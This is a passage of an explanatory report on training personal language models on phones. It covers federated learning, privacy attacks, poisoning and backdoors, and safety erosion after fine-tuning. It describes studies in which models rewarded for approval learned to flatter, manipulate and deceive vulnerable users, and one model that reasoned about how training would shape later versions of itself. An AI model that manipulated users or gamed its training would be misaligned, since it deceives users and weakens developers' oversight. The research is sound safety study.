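The Olympiad score took much more computation than an ordinary answer because the model wrote proofs, checked them for errors and revised them. Long answers also limit the model's practical use on other hard tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reports that the model averaged 84,000 output tokens per task in its general test of ability. At 30 tokens per second, a phone would take 47 minutes to complete one task, even if it didn't slow down from the heat.

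Running these models on a phone is also much easier than training them there. The largest model that Geyko and colleagues trained on an iPhone had 8 billion parameters, and it could learn only from very short examples. Someone changing a model with 15 or 27 billion parameters would probably train it on a larger computer and copy the result to the phone. The complete training runs on phones so far used models of up to 4 billion parameters, which are generally weaker, but models of that size are improving too. In Apple's comparison of its new 3-billion-parameter model with the previous one, people preferred the new model's answer on 45.6 per cent of prompts and the old model's on 23.3 per cent.

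## What changes when many devices train one shared model?

In federated learning, ten million phones can train one shared model instead of ten million separate ones. The developer can test that model before release and replace it everywhere if it fails, but each phone has some influence over the model everyone else uses.

### Federated averaging

Google researchers introduced the standard method, federated averaging. As McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, describe it, training proceeds in rounds:

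1. The server picks a random group of available devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data, usually for several steps.
3. Each device sends back its new weights, or just the difference from the old ones. This difference is the device's update.
4. The server averages the results, counting devices with more data more heavily, and uses the average as the model for the next round.

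If device k has n_k examples, the devices in the round have n examples between them, and w_k is a weight after training on device k, the new shared weight is

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 2.0, and three devices train it.

| Device | Examples | Weight after training | Update | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 2.4 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 400 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
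| C | 100 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 0.1 |

The server calculates

0.5 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.26

Device C moved the weight furthest, but it had few examples. If all three devices counted equally, the result would be 2.43.

Letting devices train for several steps before reporting back cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with the simpler method of having each device compute one gradient per round. This mattered because McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and to take part only while charging and on free wi-fi.

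Averaging the devices' weights works because all the devices start from the same model. In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each on different images, and averaged their weights. The averaged network performed better than both originals when they had started from the same weights, but much worse than either when they had started from different random weights.

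### Gboard

Google uses federated learning to train the language models in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. These models suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than a 3-billion-parameter assistant. At least 6,500 phones took part in each round of training, and training took between 430 and 3,600 rounds.

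By July 2025, all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one user. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that adapting small models to what people type on phones improved key measures of typing by 3 to 13 per cent.

The benefit depends on what the new model replaces. In Germany, it replaced an older model that only counted word sequences, and users picked its suggestions 8.3 per cent more often. In the United States, it replaced a neural network trained without differential privacy, and users picked its suggestions 0.4 per cent less often. The American comparison is a better guide to how much differential privacy reduced the model's usefulness, and the reduction seems to have been very small.

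Larger models are harder to train this way. Xu and Zhang write that training large language models on phones "stresses current federated learning systems", which may lack the computing power and bandwidth. At 16 bits per weight, an update to all 3 billion weights of a phone assistant would be 6 GB and take an hour and 40 minutes to upload at 1 MB per second. An update to an adapter with 2.4 million weights would take about five seconds. But the phone would still have to run the whole frozen model forwards and backwards, and the server would need thousands of phones to do this in every round.

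Google worked around the problem for Gboard's proofreading feature, which uses a large model. Another large model writes artificial text messages, and small models trained by federated learning help estimate which messages most resemble real typing. The proofreading model then trains on the artificial messages, with more weight on the most realistic ones.

### What an update can reveal

Even if messages stay on the phone, the update it sends can reveal their contents. McMahan and colleagues warned in 2016 that, for some simple models, an update shows exactly which words the user has entered. Training on a sentence raises the model's scores for the words in it and lowers the scores for other words, so the changes can reveal which words the sentence contained.

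Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tested this on a model they had extracted from Gboard. They trained it on sets of 16 to 256 short text messages, then used the resulting update to recover the words with high accuracy, and often whole sentences. Adding random noise to the update gave little protection unless there was enough noise to make the model substantially worse. They produced these updates themselves rather than intercepting them from real users, but a server that receives each device's update separately would have everything the attack needs.

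Other participants may also be able to recover text. Every device sees the shared model before and after a round, so it can work out the average update and subtract its own part. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered up to 80.2 per cent of the other participants' sentences word for word this way, and every sentence they recovered was genuine. Their attack assumes that the server averages plain gradients and adds no noise. Averaging alone is therefore not enough to protect participants' text, but the result doesn't show that Gboard's users are exposed, because Gboard adds noise and combines updates from thousands of phones.

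### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In a common design, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B agree on 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 5. The three devices from the example send

- A: 0.4 + 7 + 3 = 10.4
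- B: −0.1 − 7 + 5 = −2.1
- C: 1.0 − 3 − 5 = −7.0

The secret numbers cancel, so the total is 1.3, the sum of the real updates. Real systems use very large random integers, so each message on its own looks meaningless. They also need a way to recover when a phone drops out and leaves its secret numbers uncancelled.

Secure aggregation protects users from a server that tries to inspect their individual updates, but not from the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which needs only the average. Training was also notably slower when Xu and colleagues used it for two Gboard models. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that earlier versions saw limited use because phones had to stay online through several exchanges with the server. Google's newer version needs only one message from each phone, but Google built it to collect statistics about how on-device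 features perform, not to train models.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one phone. Gboard's training does this in two steps. First, if a phone's update exceeds a fixed overall size, the phone scales it down to that size, which is called clipping. Then the server adds random noise to the sum of the updates. In this version, every phone's update gets equal weight, however many messages the phone holds.

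With a limit of 0.5, the three updates in the example become +0.4, −0.1 and +0.5, which add up to 0.8. Gboard's noise typically has a standard deviation seven times the limit, or 3.5 here, so it would obscure the sum from three phones. But if 6,500 phones each push the weight up by 0.1, the sum is 650, and noise of that size barely changes it. The model can therefore learn a phrase that thousands of people use, while the noise hides one that only one person types.

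Epsilon (ε) measures the strength of the guarantee. Let M be the training procedure, D the data from all the phones, and D′ the same data without one phone's contribution. For any set S of possible trained models, differential privacy requires

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same with D and D′ swapped. In other words, removing one phone's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Gboard's δ is one in ten billion.

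For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular phone's messages were in the training data. If ε is 1, studying the model can raise that to at most 73 per cent, ignoring δ. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995 per cent. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes an ε of 1 as strong and 10 as reasonable, and gives values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than 30 Gboard models. It adds that attempts to extract private data suggest such models may be more private than the worst case allows. That is reassuring, but those attempts tested only particular attacks, while the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

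A low ε is easier to achieve with more users. For Brazilian Portuguese, Google reached an ε of 0.994 by using over 12,000 phones per round and letting each phone join at most two of the 2,000 rounds. The same improved algorithm gave an ε of 3.42 for Spain's much smaller population. People who use less common languages may therefore get weaker protection.

Even a low ε covers only the trained model, not the updates that phones send, so users still have to trust the server or use secure aggregation. It doesn't stop the model from learning something that many people type, even if they would all prefer to keep it private. Privacy losses also add up when the same phone helps train one model after another. ε doesn't measure whether the model is accurate or safe.

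### Google's move to protected servers

In Google's original system, phone owners could not check what the server did with their updates, including whether it added the noise. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of the main unsolved problems. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's solution, which moves the training off the phone.

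Phones now encrypt their training examples and upload them. The server can decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its operator shouldn't be able to read. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to use the data. Outside experts can read those programs and confirm that they add enough noise. The decryption keys are meant to expire after a set time, such as 30 days.

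The new system gives each phone much less work, so more phones can take part. For a Japanese model, the old system trained for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. Google also tested an English model from the new system against its existing one, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the number of corrections were about the same, but the new model's measured privacy loss was a third as large, and it trained in three weeks instead of two months.

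Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it proposed in 2024, but it is not on-device learning, because the raw data leave the phone. Users now depend on the enclave's security, and Gascón and Raykova note that researchers regularly find ways for information to leak out of enclaves. A successful attack could now expose the messages themselves, instead of the updates that an attack on the old server would have exposed.

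Moving the work to servers could also allow larger models, but the largest so far has had 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the enclaves and faster communication between machines.

### Harmful updates

A bad update to a phone's own model harms that phone's owner, but in federated learning it becomes part of a shared model that may go to millions of people. In a poisoning attack, a participant deliberately trains on misleading examples or sends a fabricated update. The aim may be to make the whole model worse or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. *RAIN* (2026) points out that the server can't see how a device trained, so it can check only the update itself.

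Clipping limits how much one device can change the shared model. If device C in the example sent +100 instead of +1.0, and all three devices counted equally, the average update would jump from 0.43 to 33.4. With updates clipped at 0.5, the average would be 0.27 in both cases. In a Gboard round, one phone would be only one of at least 6,500, and Google restricts how often it can join. But clipping doesn't limit an update's direction, so an attacker who controls many phones can make their small updates all push the same way.

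Another weakness is that a dishonest phone could skip clipping, since each phone clips its own update in the procedure that Xu and colleagues published. Their privacy guarantee covers only well-behaved devices. A server that receives separate updates can check their sizes and clip them again, but secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Some researchers have proposed having each device supply a cryptographic proof that its update is within the size limit.

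Robust averaging goes further by reducing the influence of unusual updates. Suppose five devices send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 100. The ordinary average is 20.2, but the median is 0.3. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 0.3. Another method, Krum, selects an update that is close to many of the others.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that compares the direction of each update with that of the sum of all the updates, discards those that differ too much, and averages the rest. In the paper's tests with several kinds of poisoning, the model lost less than 4 per cent of its accuracy on average. The server also publishes a proof that it followed the rules, which outsiders can check within minutes without seeing anyone's update. This is useful when the participants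 don't trust the server either.

The test was designed for a group of organisations, not millions of phones, and the method assumes that at most half the participants are dishonest. Average accuracy also doesn't fully measure safety, because a backdoor may leave ordinary answers unchanged.

Robust averaging is harder with phones because their owners differ so much. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that some of these methods work less well when participants have different kinds of data. An honest user who writes in a minority dialect may send an update that looks suspicious, so a strict filter could make the keyboard worse for the people whose language it already handles badly. Meanwhile, a careful attacker can keep a harmful update within the normal range.

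### Hiding updates makes them harder to inspect

Most robust averaging methods need the separate updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide from the server. In the earlier example, the server has only the total of 1.3, so it can't calculate a median or identify which device sent +1.0. If the new model turns out to be harmful, the server also can't trace the problem to a particular phone.

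Cryptography can in principle compare updates without revealing them, but sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes far more computation than adding them. Lesaignoux and colleagues avoided this extra computation by letting their server see every update, so their system hides users' updates from outsiders but not from the server.

Google's enclaves may offer a better compromise. Phones send examples to an enclave, where a known program does the training, so an attacker who controls a phone can't submit an arbitrary update or skip the clipping, but can still send harmful examples. A program inside the enclave could look for them, but Google's engineers couldn't read the examples to find out what went wrong. Daly and colleagues tested privacy, participation and typing quality, but didn't test resistance to poisoning.

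The choice between shared and local training therefore affects who can be harmed and who is able to notice.

| | Local training | Federated averaging | Training in enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | Nothing | An update | Encrypted examples |
| Who a harmful contribution can affect | That phone's user | Everyone who receives the shared model | Everyone who receives the shared model |
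| Can the developer test the model before release? | No, because it doesn't exist yet | Yes | Yes |
| Can the developer trace a harmful contribution? | Not without access to the phone | Possibly, unless secure aggregation hides the updates | Not by reading the examples |

Shared training has a clear advantage in catching ordinary errors, because Google can try a new Gboard model on some of its users first. A backdoor is much harder to find this way, since testers would have to happen upon the trigger.

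Local training confines a bad update to one device only if the cause is also confined to that device. If phones learned from incoming email, a single mass mailing could alter a million personal models in a similar way. A fault in the training software could do the same. Each owner might notice that her assistant had become slightly odd, but without a way to test the models on people's devices, nobody would know that all of them had changed.

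## Does a model stay safe after training on a user's ordinary data?

Training on a user's ordinary data can undo some of a personal model's safety training, even without an attack or a software fault. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a language model refuse fewer harmful requests. Results from later experiments range from a collapse in refusals to an improvement in safety, depending on the model, the data, the training method and how researchers measured safety.

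### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on popular public datasets (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with good responses, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. Each fine-tuning run made one pass through one dataset.

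Before and after training, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
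| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data. Ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. But a company can screen out harmful examples, whereas a filter for offensive content would have caught nothing in the harmless Alpaca dataset.

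Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models worse, perhaps because they make each change to the weights larger or more erratic. The smallest batch in these tests had 16 examples, while a phone may process one at a time. More passes through the data didn't necessarily make the models worse.

Both models are now old. Qi and colleagues also updated every weight in their main tests on Llama 2, while a phone would almost certainly train an adapter instead.

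### Adapters and full fine-tuning

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on newer models, using the same kind of harmful requests and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, after five passes through examples from Alpaca. The knowledge test, MMLU, has four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

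| Training | Examples | Unsafe answers | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Every weight | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Adapter | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Every weight | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Adapter | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The collapse after 100 examples is the most dramatic result, but a developer would probably notice something was wrong, because the model also lost much of its general knowledge. After 5,000 examples with full fine-tuning, it did little better than guessing.

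The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because the model would still seem to work. Its knowledge score fell by only about three points, but it gave unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful requests. The same treatment had a much smaller effect on Qwen2.5 7B, where unsafe answers rose from 7.3 to 9.1 per cent.

Adding refusal examples beforehand didn't reliably help Llama stay safe. A version with 256 extra refusal examples gave no unsafe answers at first. After adapter training on 100 harmless examples, it gave unsafe answers to 24.5 per cent of requests, ten times as many as the ordinary version.

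### The Canadian study

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety researchers should check whether a fine-tuned model has learned its task. Otherwise they may be measuring models that nobody would use, since few developers would choose training settings without that check. Researchers at Canada's National Research Council did the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

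They trained adapters on four models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Each model learned five harmless datasets separately:

- Alpaca, with general instructions
- GSM8k, with school mathematics problems and worked solutions
- Science10k, with science questions and reasoned answers
- ARC, with multiple-choice science questions that need a single letter as the answer
- BoolQ, with true-or-false questions about a passage

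For every combination, the researchers tried four adapter settings: rank 16 or 64, applied either to two matrices in each attention layer or to all the main matrices in the model. This made 80 training runs in total. Each run made five passes through its data, and they tested the model after every pass.

The safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to recognize unsafe content, to judge the answers. They also measured accuracy on the four datasets with checkable answers.

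Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes, then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Qwen3 4B, which started with a high rate of harmful answers, became safer. Only the 1-billion-parameter model was less safe on average. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so a developer who chose the most accurate version would often get one of the safer ones. The researchers don't know why safety recovers.

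The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from the most accurate adapter for each model and dataset.

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8k | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

This result is much more reassuring than Guo and colleagues' 44.8 per cent. Both teams trained adapters on the same Llama 8B model with the same learning rate and number of passes, but their data, test prompts, judges and some adapter settings differed. A phone that stops training after one or two passes to save its battery may miss the recovery, because harmfulness tended to be highest at that point.

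### When judges mistake nonsense for danger

After training on thousands of single-letter answers to ARC's science questions, the Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, so the two high figures for ARC don't mean that the training taught the models to help with harmful requests.

Similarly, a Llama model trained on BoolQ's true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder. Llama Guard judged this answer unsafe, although it wouldn't help anyone destroy evidence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think Llama Guard fails here because such exchanges differ from those it was trained on.

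The researchers detected the problem by measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly. In Qwen3 4B, average harmfulness and perplexity rose together. They recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score so that readers can tell whether a model is dangerous or broken.

Sensible answers also caused disagreements. A second judge checked whether each answer complied with the request. A model can respond to a harmful question without giving dangerous help, for instance by explaining the risks, so compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates. The 1-billion-parameter model's answers often became less harmful but more compliant.

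Whether a model seemed safer or less safe after training could also depend on the test prompts. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B gave far fewer harmful answers than before to the prompts in SORRY-Bench, but more to those in BeaverTails-Intent.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting. A model trained on a phone owner's messages would be prone to this because those messages contain few or no refusals. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why training often weakens refusals more than other abilities.

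One proposed reason is that refusals depend on only a few combinations of weights. Guo and colleagues measured this with squared gradients, as elastic weight consolidation does, but looked for combinations that matter jointly. The most important combinations accounted for 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27 per cent for science questions. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one part of the last layer, while science answers became 1.2 times as sensitive.

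They conclude that the model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose in the later layers, but the scores for words that begin a helpful answer rose sooner and higher. Ten example refusals were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what is harmful.

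Another of their tests is less convincing. They copied the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. But the model calculates its next word almost directly from that output, so copying it would restore most of the behaviour even if the damage had occurred in an earlier layer.

The training examples may also directly counteract what the model learned in safety training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build on the idea that a model tends to revert towards its pre-trained behaviour because it learned from far more text in pre-training than in safety training. They expected this effect to be strongest for examples with large gradients, where the correct answer differs most from what the model would have written.

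Researchers trained models on sets of 3,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, chosen by gradient size or at random. Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 2.1 per cent of harmful requests. The rate rose to 18.4 per cent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent with random examples and 5.8 per cent with medium-gradient examples. The three sets ranked in the same order for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the large-gradient examples also moved the models' outputs closer to those of their pre-trained versions.

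Many of these examples had very short answers, whereas chat models tend to write long ones. This could matter for a phone that learns from text messages, because a message like "ok see u at 8" is harmless but very different from an assistant's usual prose.

Avoiding the worst examples may not keep a model safe. Guo and colleagues selected examples by gradient direction rather than gradient size. Full fine-tuning on the 100 examples least similar to harmful training data still led to unsafe answers for 52.7 per cent of requests, compared with 76.2 per cent with random examples.

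A third idea about how the damage builds up is that a safe model's weights lie within a region of possible settings that researchers call a safety basin. Small changes within this region make little difference to safety, but safety falls steeply at the edge.

### Tracking drift in a dangerous direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the direction in which models' weights moved during training. They trained a copy of each model on unsafe examples to make it harmful, and the difference between its weights and the original's gave them a "danger direction". They found a safety direction the same way, using a copy given more safety training. A model became less safe when they moved its weights along the danger direction and safer when they moved them along the safety direction.

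If θ₀ is the list of the model's original weights, θ_t the list after t training steps, and d the danger direction scaled to length 1, the drift towards danger is

p(t) = (θ_t − θ₀) · d

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, using an adapter. Drift towards danger rose steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. As the drift went from 0 to 6, the model's score from an automatic safety judge fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

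Drift towards danger also increased in all six combinations of three models and two datasets. The late collapse was less consistent, since Llama 3.1 declined fairly evenly when trained on Alpaca. More data made the results worse, with Qwen3 8B's final score falling from 3.8 with 3,000 Alpaca examples to −0.3 with 50,000.

These results seem to conflict with the recovery in the Canadian study, but the learning rates may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used a rate one fortieth as high for this experiment, so their ten passes may cover only the early stage in which the Canadian models also got worse. Because the collapse came late, someone who tests a personal model only after its first few updates could miss the harm that later ones do.

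### Giving each example a risk score

If some examples cause more drift than others, a developer could look for them before training. Wang and colleagues' method, SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation), works as follows:

1. Calculate how one training step on the example would change the weights.
2. Scale this change to length 1, separately for each matrix that has an adapter.
3. Measure how far the change points in the danger direction, and subtract how far it points in the safety direction.
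4. Add up the results for all the matrices.

In a model with two weights, let the danger direction be (0.6, 0.8) and the safety direction (−0.6, 0.8). A message that would change the weights by (0.8, 0.6) gets

(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) − (−0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96

A message that would change them by (−0.8, 0.6) gets a score of −0.96, so it should be safer to train on. Neither score depends on whether the message contains an offensive word.

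To test the method, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly by risk and trained a separate copy of the model on each of five groups of 1,000. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after this training.

| Model | Highest risk | High | Middle | Low | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
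| Llama 2 7B | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The choice of examples therefore made a large difference, even though they all came from the same harmless dataset. Rankings from an 8-billion-parameter model also worked for a 32-billion-parameter model, and rankings from Llama worked for Qwen.

A simpler method, which uses an existing safety judge to score the text of each example, separated the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups nearly as well as SQSD, with an average gap of 43.8 percentage points compared with 49.9. But it seldom put the groups in between in the right order.

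Scaling each change to the same length was essential. Without it, short replies got high scores whether or not they were risky, and the gap for Qwen3 8B on Dolly shrank from 68.7 points to 12.5. This casts some doubt on using gradient size alone, as Bach and colleagues do, and makes it harder to say how risky a phone owner's short messages would be.

A phone could in principle calculate these scores itself, since it already computes the gradients for training. The developer would have to ship the two directions with the model. But anyone who extracted the danger direction from the phone could add it to the weights to make the model less safe on purpose.

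### What happens over many updates?

Most of these experiments trained a model once, whereas a personal model might train every week. Bach and colleagues came closer to this by training Qwen3 4B on four tasks in sequence. After training on all the data, 16.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 11.8 per cent after training on a random fifth of it and 6 per cent after training on a fifth chosen for medium-sized gradients. Both the amount of training and the choice of examples seem to affect safety.

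Four tasks are still few compared with a year of weekly updates. They also came from fixed datasets, so what the model wrote couldn't affect what it learned next, the way it could on a phone.

A feedback loop arises when a model's outputs influence its later training data. If the phone's owner sends the model's draft unchanged, the phone may treat it as an example of her own writing and train on it. Her approval can also determine which outputs the model learns from.

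For example, suppose half of an assistant's comments on its owner's plans are praise and half are criticism. She approves 80 per cent of the praise but only 40 per cent of the criticism, so out of 100 comments she approves 40 of praise and 20 of criticism. If the model trains only on approved comments and learns to copy that mix, 67 per cent of its next comments will be praise. After a second update the share is 80 per cent, and after a third it is 89 per cent. These invented numbers show how a user's mild preference for praise can make a model increasingly sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear, even when no training example is harmful.

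In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested a stronger version of this loop by using reinforcement learning to reward language models for approval from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get that approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to target those users and behave appropriately with everyone else.

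The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people. It does suggest a particular danger for personal models. A shared model has to identify which users are vulnerable, but a personal model gets all its feedback from one person. If that person responds well to flattery, there is no feedback from other users to counteract it.

A model can also become less safe by training on tasks it sets for itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had written their own coding problems and trained on solving them. All of them became less safe, and tests every ten training steps showed a gradual decline. Some had started without a developer's usual post-training, so they had less safety training to lose. In another test, a model that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites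 before training itself, but did neither afterwards.

A model can become less safe even if its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a 480-billion-parameter coding model collect notes on strategies from ordinary software work. With these notes in its prompt, the model refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. In tests with invented records of past customers, several leading models of 2025 copied whatever had earned good feedback, even when it was wrong for the new case. One reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Systems that adapt by retrieving notes or past records therefore need safety tests too.

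### Models that reason about their own training

Some models can also take their future training into account. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, noticed this in transcripts from routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later versions of itself. For example, it considered that a bad action could become more likely in future if training reinforced it.

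In these cases, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developer's goals. A model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit came from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

The report was not about phones, and it gives no evidence that small personal models reason this way. When a phone trains on messages that its owner wrote herself, the model cannot influence the examples. It could do so only if the phone trained on the model's own outputs or on feedback about them.

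### From servers to months on a phone

None of these experiments tested a model's refusals over months of training on one person's data. They mostly used public datasets of instructions and answers, in batches of several examples, whereas the phone would train on private messages, often one at a time, with the frozen weights stored at 4 bits. The safety tests were also mainly openly harmful requests in English, so they wouldn't show whether a model that drafts texts had become more willing to write a cruel reply to a friend.

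Even the amount of training is hard to compare. The iPhone run on 405 reviews processed 1,215 examples, counting repeats. Guo and colleagues' adapters processed 500 examples in the small test, which did no harm to the ordinary Llama model, and 25,000 in the large test, which did a great deal of harm. By number of examples, one phone run is much closer to the small test. But the phone updated the weights after every example, so it made 1,215 updates, more than the roughly 785 in the large test. The effect also depends on the size of each update.

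The risk over a year depends partly on whether each update starts from the previous adapter or from the base model. If the phone kept training the same adapter with a run of that size every week, it would process about 63,000 examples in a year, well beyond Guo and colleagues' largest test. If it trained a new adapter from the base model each week, drift from earlier weeks wouldn't carry over in the weights. But the phone would have to keep the old messages to train on, and if the model had drafted any of them, training on them would bring back the feedback loop.

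## Can training be limited so that an update keeps safe behaviour?

A developer can try to protect a personal model's refusals by limiting the direction in which training moves the weights, the examples the phone trains on, or the range of values each weight may take. The storage figures below are for the rank-8 adapter from the earlier LoRA example, which covers two matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 weights in each of 36 layers and takes up 4.7 MB at 16 bits.

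### Safe LoRA: keeping updates near the safety training

Many developers of open-weight models publish one version with safety training and one without. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the difference between the two to correct an adapter after training:

1. For each layer with an adapter, subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
2. Build a projection matrix, Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying an update by Ĉ keeps only the part that lies along directions found in V.
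3. Train the adapter as usual and calculate its update, ΔW.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and its projection, ĈΔW.
5. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Suppose a layer has two weights, (1.6, 1.8) in the aligned model and (1.0, 1.0) in the unaligned one. Then V is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If training produces the update (0.5, −0.2), the part along V has length

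0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14

and the projected update is 0.14 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.084, 0.112). The original update has length 0.54, so the similarity is 0.14 / 0.54 = 0.26. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA uses the projected update. An update of (0.4, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.96, so it stays as it is.

Safe LoRA can fail to catch an update that reverses safety training. In the same example, the update (−0.3, −0.4) would undo half of the safety training, but Safe LoRA keeps it because it lies exactly along V and so has a similarity of 1. The method checks whether an update uses the same directions as the safety training, but not whether it moves forwards or backwards along them. V also includes everything else the model learned in post-training, such as how to hold a conversation.

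The exact formula also has no effect if V is square and safety training changed the layer in every direction, because Ĉ is then the identity matrix. Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which scales each direction according to how much post-training changed it. On a server GPU, building C took 0.009 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for Ĉ, and C gave slightly safer models.

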